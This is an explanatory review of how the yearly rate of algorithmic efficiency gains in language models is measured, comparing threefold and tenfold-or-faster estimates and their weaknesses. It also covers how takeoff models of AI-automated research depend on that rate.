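# How trustworthy are measurements of algorithmic efficiency gains used in takeoff models

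## What an efficiency gain is and why takeoff forecasts need its rate

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a training method gets from a given amount of computation. It rises when researchers find a better network design, training procedure, or set of training data. A developer can then match earlier performance with less computation, or get better performance from the same amount. The yearly rate of improvement is a central input to takeoff models, which are mathematical models of how fast AI progress goes once AI systems do much of AI research. Nobody knows this rate well. In the February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI collected published estimates and found error bars that stretch from around 1.1 times to 300 times a year.

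### Compute, loss and the curve between them

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it better predicts the text it is shown. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, an approximation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Frontier models need far more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year.

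The standard measure of performance at this stage is loss, a model's error in predicting text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers scale up. Ho and colleagues start from a formula of this kind, a scaling law:

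L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, while the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Each compute budget has a best split between model size and amount of text, and plotting the best loss at each budget gives a curve that falls as compute rises. Researchers draw the same kind of curve for scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but that curve rises with compute.

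### The compute-equivalent gain

Ho's essay describes a better training method as shifting the curve to the left, so each level of performance takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain formally. Let A be the old method and A′ the new one. If A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A. For example, if the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 5.

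One can also measure the gain from a fixed amount of compute, C, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) do in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimate the larger amount, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to match an improved model that uses C, then divide C′ by C. The two procedures agree, and the gain is a single number, as long as the two performance curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale of compute. Otherwise the gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured, which is why Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of C.

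The size of an efficiency gain also depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues studied improvements in post-training, the stage after a model's general training on text (pretraining) that shapes its behaviour and skills. One of their cases is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that learned from human examples and preferences. They put its compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to improve performance broadly and many post-training improvements do not.

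Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the cumulative efficiency gain, which is the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a software efficiency of 2 has the same effect as doubling physical compute. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows fifteenfold.

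The idea works less well for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can sharply cut the small model's training compute, but as Ho's essay points out, it does not let a developer with a fixed budget exceed the larger model's capabilities. The compute savings from matching an existing capability can therefore overstate how much the same methods would improve the most capable models.

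### From a yearly factor to a five-year forecast

Writers quote rates as yearly factors, halving times, or log points, and each can be converted into the others. The log-point figure is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold yearly gain is ln 3, or 1.10 log points. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. It equals ln 2 divided by the log-point figure, which in this example is 0.693/1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Log points are convenient because they add where factors multiply. For example, fivefold growth in physical compute is 1.61 log points, and adding the 1.10 from efficiency gives 2.71, the natural logarithm of fifteen.

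*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, so the average gain over those seven years was 0.94 log points a year. At that rate, the training time needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year and halves about every nine months.

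Differences between rates that look modest over one year become very large over several.

| Gain per year | Log points per year | Halving time | Gain after five years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 12 months | 32 times | 10 years |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 243 times | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 100,000 times | 3 years |

After five years, the tenfold rate produces 3,125 times as much efficiency as the twofold rate. Physical training compute, growing fivefold a year, would rise by the same factor. So a forecaster who does not know which rate is right is as uncertain about effective compute after five years as one who does not know whether training runs will keep growing at their recent pace or stop growing.

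### How takeoff models use the rate

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of computing hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes the loop behind it. AI systems that can do all of AI research find better software, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these find further improvements. Diminishing returns slow this loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

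Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show when progress speeds up or slows down. In it, progress consists of writing papers, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the first doubling takes 2 months and the second 1.5, and progress speeds up. Progress holds a steady pace if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

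Takeoff models express this balance as the returns to software research, r: the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research input produces. If twice the cumulative research gives twice the efficiency, r is 1; if it gives four times the efficiency, r is 2. When both quantities grow steadily, forecasters can estimate it from two growth rates:

r ≈ growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

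Both rates are in log points. The threshold is r = 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. More elaborate models keep a threshold of this form. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs if and only if a returns parameter exceeds 1, although that parameter also reflects how quickly the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks.

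The measured rate of efficiency progress is the numerator of the formula, so any error in it causes an error in r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year, which gives r = 1, the threshold. If research input tripled but efficiency only doubled, r would be 0.63, and if efficiency grew tenfold, r would be 2.1. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration also multiplies r by two other terms, so r alone does not determine whether it is met. One term is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and the other is how much capability increases as efficiency improves. The measured efficiency rate also sets the starting speed of a simulated takeoff. Chan and colleagues start their simulation with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and *GATE* uses existing growth rates of software efficiency to set the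 productivity of its spending on software research.

### Why nobody can read the rate off directly

To estimate the rate from existing models, a researcher needs to know each model's training compute, capability, and release date. Release dates are public, but most compute figures are not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers' openness each year, found companies most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues call data on training compute since 2024 scarce, and training methods are often trade secrets. Capability is hard to track because models reach the top of a benchmark within a few years, after which it no longer separates better models from worse ones.

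Estimates based on too little data can be absurd. Ho's essay gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho doubts that the difference reflects real progress in methods, since two companies can differ in skill, data or spending at the same point in time. Larger datasets reduce this noise but leave a more basic problem. Cunningham and colleagues explain that analysts usually count any improvement not explained by growth in compute as algorithmic progress, much as economists infer productivity growth from the output that labour and capital don't explain. An error in the compute figures, or in the assumed relationship between compute and capability, therefore appears as a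 change in efficiency.

Controlled experiments would avoid much of this. A researcher would carefully tune an old method, train it across a range of compute budgets and compare it with a new one on the same test. Ho and colleagues describe an example from image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues date that fall to the years 2012 to 2019, which makes it about 1.7-fold a year. Such experiments are rare and small for language models because they are expensive at the sizes that matter, and companies have little commercial reason to spend a frontier budget on an obsolete method. Most published rates for language models are therefore observational estimates, which analysts infer from models that others built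 for other purposes.

This evidence has led to three views of the rate. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss in pretraining halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain a year. Many takeoff models use that figure. Ho's 2026 essay puts the rate at around tenfold a year when post-training is included, and some estimates are higher. Gundlach and colleagues question what such figures measure. They attribute most of the gain they can account for to a few changes whose advantage grows with compute, above all the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On their account, a good part of the measured progress came from training the same few designs at larger and larger scales, and it would slow if training compute stopped growing.

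## The view that training efficiency improves about threefold a year

The threefold estimate comes from research that began with image recognition and moved on to language models. Its supporters can cite more than one dataset and method. Several later estimates, based on the prices of AI services and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, were also close to threefold.

### From image recognition to language models

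Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated their 44-fold gain over AlexNet by comparing how much compute classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a classifier had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the compute for each training run by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many operations per image. On this measure, the required compute halved every 16 months.

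The result depends somewhat on how the models were set up. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have cut the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold, or 1.6 times a year over seven years. They also gave the newer models a smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Dividing 44 by those factors leaves an 11- to 22-fold gain, or 1.4 to 1.6 times a year.

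Even so, they thought 44-fold was probably an underestimate. Measuring efficiency against a target that some model has already reached leaves out any breakthroughs that first made the target reachable, and other tasks showed faster gains. In machine translation, the transformer matched a design from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used statistics instead of new training runs. They gathered published ImageNet results for more than a hundred classifiers and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, data and publication year. The equation treats any advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute and data as algorithmic progress. The fit gave a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent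 to a 2.5-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.4 to 10.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap between this estimate and the 16-month figure partly to the choice of target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so the measured gain is small, while a hard target might take it an enormous amount. In their fitted model, the halving time drops from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. But AlexNet scores about 63% on that scale, where the model still gives a halving time of less than eight months, so the choice of target cannot explain the gap by itself. Of the two estimates, only the 16-month figure is based on actual retraining.

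### Fitting an equation to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the statistical method to text. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 of these, they had all the inputs to the equation: test score, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text. They used at most three models per paper in the main fit so that a few papers wouldn't dominate it.

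The scores come from three long-established benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older English corpus. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The equation starts from the scaling law for loss, with its separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both multipliers grow exponentially:

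N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates in log points. If parameter efficiency has doubled since the reference date, a new model with one billion parameters counts as an old one with two billion. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = E + a/N_effᵅ + b/D_effᵝ

The fit has to separate the effect of scale on the loss from the effect of time, which it does by comparing models of different sizes from around the same date and models of similar size from different dates. In the preferred version, the constants a and b differ across the three test texts, but the exponents and growth rates are the same. The team set E to zero because the data were insufficient to estimate it, and found that including it made little difference to the halving time.

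The last step converts a fall in loss into a saving in compute. In the preprint's fit, the data term shrinks by 0.036 log points a year from the date alone. Its exponent, β, is 0.040, so each log point of extra data shrinks the same term by 0.040. A year of progress is therefore worth 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 log points of data. For parameters, the calculation is 0.004/0.068, or 0.06. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add:

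halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years

The fitted equation implies that training efficiency doubles every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted it many times on random resamples of the data and report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That median corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4, so "threefold" is rounded up.

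Neither growth rate on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero. In resamples where one is high, the other tends to be low, and only their sum is reasonably stable. The fit therefore gives little information about whether the gains came from better use of parameters or better use of data. It also cannot distinguish better use of data from higher-quality data.

The halving time held up under many checks. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the preferred version explained about 91% of the variation. Allowing for differences in how models split text into tokens changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.0 months. Researchers may also have drifted towards more flattering test procedures, but the estimate implies that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which Ho and colleagues consider too much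 for such drift to explain. Longer context windows, which let a model take more text into account at once, may matter more. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer context was 10 to 60% as large as that from algorithmic progress, although the team regards longer context as partly a product of better algorithms.

Two assumptions matter more than these details. One is that software quality depends only on the date, so the equation assigns the same quality to every developer in a given month, from a university group to the best-funded company. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and offers a first-pass figure of a ninefold overstatement.

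The equation also applies the same efficiency multiplier to a tiny model as to a huge one. Ho and colleagues tried alternatives in which the exponents differ or change over time, so that the advantage of newer methods can grow with compute. These predicted the left-out models nearly as well, explaining 88 to 91% of the variation, so the good fit of the preferred equation is weak evidence for a constant multiplier. The team also warned against extrapolating it. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. When they refitted the equation to the 127 models that were not transformers, the central estimate stayed near nine months, but the interval widened enough to include a decline in efficiency.

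### Revisions and a wider interval

Whitfill also found a bug in the code behind the estimate. According to the notes to Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the bug did not change the numbers much. Updated data did change the interval, which the essay now gives as 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the central estimate still threefold.

The revised figures are in the version of the paper published by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Comparing them with the preprint's figures shows where most of the width comes from.

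| Version | Equations used | Halving time in months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Preprint | Ten best, pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| Conference | Preferred one | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Conference | All those compared, pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

The preprint's abstract gave the narrower interval from the preferred equation, while the abstract of the Ho and colleagues conference paper gives the pooled interval, rounded to 2 to 22 months. The preprint's pooled results were already extremely wide, so most of the apparent widening comes from including uncertainty about which equation is right. The pooled interval represents the uncertainty better, because nobody knows the right equation. Its fastest rate is not very informative, however, because rounding 1.7 months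 to 2 lowers it from 133 times a year to 64, and the team says there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest rates.

The revision also raised the preferred equation's estimate from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold a year. The familiar threefold figure is now closer to the median estimate across many equations than to the preferred equation's estimate.

A simpler check, which avoids the assumed equation, gives progress slower than threefold a year in its latest results. It involves picking an older model, finding later ones with about the same loss, and plotting how their training compute fell. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues do this for two reference models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and get halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year. They had used a different set of reference models in the preprint, two of which gave halving times of six to seven months. They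 do not rely on this method, because each line runs through only a handful of models and its slope depends on the reference chosen.

### Estimates from prices, task lengths and single models

Developers publish prices even when they keep training compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the cost of running a model falls at a fixed level of performance. They collected prices per token from archived web pages covering April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Their largest sample, for the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then regressed the logarithm of price on score and date to estimate how much the price fell each year at a constant score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, it fell five- to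 tenfold a year.

Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that fall. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a price fall of about threefold a year.

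This result needs no estimate of training compute, which makes it the most independent of the other evidence. But it measures the efficiency of running a model (inference), whereas takeoff models usually take the threefold rate as a measure of training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* uses a rule of thumb that running cost rises with the square root of training compute, so a threefold fall in running cost would match a ninefold fall in training compute. However, developers can also make models cheaper to run by training a small model for longer, which uses more training compute, or by distilling a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, credits distillation with most of the price decline. The threefold price figure therefore can't be reliably converted into a training rate, and its match with the estimate from text loss could easily be a coincidence.

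The figure also depends on which models are included. Prices fell almost half as fast when the sample included non-frontier models, and the annual decline ranged from 1.7-fold to 31-fold depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues describe their result as similar to a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency measured experimentally with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so if the period was two full years, it comes to only about 1.8-fold a year.

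Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a measure of practical ability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. The growth rates are then related by:

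g_Y = ε × (g_A + g_C)

The elasticity ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with algorithms unchanged. Rearranging gives the rate of efficiency progress:

g_A = g_Y/ε − g_C

Estimating the elasticity ε requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. The Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which comes in several sizes, gave a value of about 0.454. A seven-month doubling time is 1.19 log points a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 log points of annual growth in effective compute. In the final estimate, algorithms account for 1.27 of these log points, a gain of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61 log points (2 to 37 times). Physical compute accounts for the remaining 1.35, or nearly fourfold growth a year.

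This estimate includes post-training and uses a measure with some economic meaning, but its weakness is the elasticity. With the other numbers unchanged, an elasticity of 0.40 would give a gain of about 5 times a year, and 0.50 would give 2.8. The measured value rests on two model families, and for one of them, Qwen, the team inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. The effect of compute also appeared to level off in the largest models. If it does, the elasticity at the frontier is lower than the measured 0.454, and the implied rate of algorithmic progress is higher. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution in applying the result beyond the two families.

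Comparing two individual models is cruder but easier to follow. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One can use the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The result implies that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, so the total gain remains very uncertain even with this direct comparison.

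Another pair of models suggests a rate near the bottom of that range. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold gain over seven years works out to 1.9 times a year, and the essay's guess is that better data was the largest contributor.

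Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a slightly higher rate. In a 2025 passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he starts from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year, thinks progress has probably sped up since, and guesses that it is now "maybe ~4x/year". The guess deserves some weight because the head of a frontier company can see experiments that outsiders cannot. But Amodei gives no calculation, and he notes that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, so his own figure may include gains that other analysts count as compute. In the essay's example, a company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs less efficiently, and engineers restore the lost performance. Counting the repair as algorithmic progress and the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice.

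### How much the agreement is worth

Supporters of the threefold view can cite estimates of about 3 from text loss, 3.5 from time horizons and 3 from prices, along with Amodei's 4 and a range of 2 to 5 from a single pair of models. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues cautiously from convergence, writing that different approaches all show that rapid rates are possible and doubting that this is a coincidence. Ho concludes that the evidence supports a gain of "several times per year" but declines to defend any exact number.

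The listed estimates are less independent than they look. Whitfill and colleagues take their figures for training compute from Epoch AI's database, and the price study also takes its benchmark results from Epoch AI. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both the price study and the 2024 paper on text loss. Amodei's guess starts from the image-recognition result. These links don't make the numbers wrong, but they could carry an error from one estimate into another. Researchers may also anchor on a well-known threefold estimate, and so check a result of 15 for mistakes more carefully than a result of 3.5.

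The estimates from text loss, time horizons and gpt-oss-20b also all use some version of the conventional model, which Cunningham and colleagues write as capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute. If the benefit of new methods depends on how much compute they run on, all three estimates are misspecified in the same way, and agreement among them would not reveal the error. The price study avoids this problem only because it measures a different quantity.

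The wide intervals weaken the argument further. The intervals for text loss (1.5 to 64) and time horizons (2 to 37) imply standard errors of roughly 1 and 0.75 log points. Two independent, unbiased estimates with such errors would typically differ by about one log point, a factor of nearly three, but these differ by less than 0.2. A match this close must be partly luck, unless the errors are correlated or the intervals are too wide. It is also weak evidence for threefold over nearby rates, because a true rate of twofold or sixfold would also lie within one standard error of both estimates.

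The evidence is better at ruling out very slow progress than very fast progress. The lower limits for text loss and time horizons are 1.5 and 2 times a year, and the retraining experiments in image recognition gave 1.7. The true rate could be 1.1 only if a serious shared flaw made most of these methods overestimate it. Both of the wide intervals, however, include tenfold. The cluster around three also depends on which studies are included. Ho's table for Epoch AI has two other sets of estimates built from similar observational data, with central figures from 6 to 20 times a year.

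## The view that progress is now closer to tenfold a year or faster

The threefold estimate from text loss covers language models released up to 2023 and measures only pretraining. Some researchers think both limits now make it too low. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out many steps of working before it answers. Models learn to do this in post-training, so a measure of pretraining doesn't include the resulting gain. The most capable models also began to improve faster that year. Epoch AI found that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Unless growth in physical compute sped up too, the faster improvement must come from better methods and data, or from more computation spent on each answer.

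### Lines through the cheapest models

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025.

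For each of 13 score levels, from 5 to 65 in steps of 5, Scher identified the first model to reach the level and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell. Only one model qualified at the top level, which leaves 12 lines. Five of them show how much the results vary.

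| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |

The median slope of the 12 lines is 16 times a year, which halves the compute needed about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes with subjective weights, giving no weight to levels of 50 and above, and got 57 times a year, rounded to 60. The median is the better summary because much of the gap between the two results comes from a single line, the one at level 45. Without it, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25, while the median hardly moves.

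Scher's overall guess, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Scher treats the falling price of running models as a small reason to prefer lower rates.

Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series provide a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and used about 11 times less training compute. That pace would give a 47-fold gain over a full year. But the newer model reasons at length and produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, so the extra computation during use offsets part of the saving in training.

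Scher also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used by any model scoring 65 would be a twentieth of that, with an 80% interval from half to one two-hundredth. Checking the forecast now requires reliable compute figures for small recent models and their scores on an unchanged version of the index.

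### One scale for many benchmarks

To track capability for longer than any single benchmark allows, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join benchmarks together through the models that took several of them. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The team fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4's fitted capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.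 The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

The capability scores contain no information about compute or dates, so a second equation has to bring in compute:

C = k × ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the capability gained from each log point of compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series, assuming that each generation used one training recipe. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

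This main analysis excludes distilled models because the compute recorded for a small model omits the compute used for the larger model it was distilled from. Developers seldom disclose distillation, so the team repeated the analysis with the distilled models included. That gave a central estimate of about fivefold, so excluding them makes little difference here.

The choice of k matters far more. A lower k implies faster progress in methods, as does a lower elasticity in the time-horizon estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper's alternative methods are largely equivalent to using different values of k.

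| Method | k | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from all models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from three Llama generations | 0.168 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Compute and release date fitted together | about 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Lines through models of similar capability | none | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |

The pooled estimate is too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. Fitting compute and release date together should separate the two effects, but compute rose in step with release date for most of the period, so the data contain little information about how much compute and methods each contributed. The value of 0.12 in that row is the fitted yearly rise in capability, 0.37, divided by ln 20.

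Even the sixfold estimate depends heavily on one Llama generation. The first two generations imply gains of five- and fourfold a year, close to the threefold view, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. The whole calculation uses 12 models, four from each generation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, nevertheless treats sixfold as an established figure for modern models and cites it without a range.

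### What reasoning training added

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates only the gain from ordinary models to reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT series. They used it to estimate how much compute a model like GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1, which they took to be its reasoning-trained counterpart. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Gains were of the same order on two mathematics tests, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition, and in a comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, although individual results in the Claude comparison ranged from 1 to 100 times.

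About half of the gain in the Claude comparison came from the training, and the other half came from letting the model think for longer, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20. Around a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken barely changed.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and puts reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. It accepts that such training is important but keeps it out of any exponential trend. An old model might indeed never acquire some of the skills this training teaches, however much text it trained on, and then no amount of compute would be equivalent. The objection is weaker for tests where larger ordinary models did steadily improve, since a developer who wants a certain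 score on those tests can choose between scale and reasoning training.

A tenfold gain from one innovation happens once, so the yearly rate it implies also depends on the period over which it is averaged. If it multiplied a threefold pretraining gain in a single year, efficiency would rise thirtyfold that year. Averaged over three years, the same innovation would raise the yearly gain from threefold to 6.5-fold. A short window around the arrival of reasoning models can therefore show a very high rate that later years may not repeat.

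After weighing this evidence in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates progress at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when all training compute is counted. Ho presents the number as a judgement that could change from day to day. Multiplying Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year from post-training by threefold from pretraining gives a similar figure, ninefold. But Anthropic offered no reasoning for its estimate, and Ho does not think it deserves much weight.

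Ho also finds the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The models came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer one's methods about a million times as efficient, and their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho suspects that better data supplied most of the gain, and that some improvements became more valuable as developers scaled up.

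### Small samples and wide intervals

The most visible weakness of the high estimates is that each trend line is fitted to few models. When Scher removed one model at a time and redrew the line, the estimated yearly gain at level 40 ranged from about 8.5 times to 17,000 times. An analysis that included less certain compute figures, among them one for xAI's Grok 4, produced a rate of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ times a year at one level. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites the 30,000-fold result as a reason to distrust the approach.

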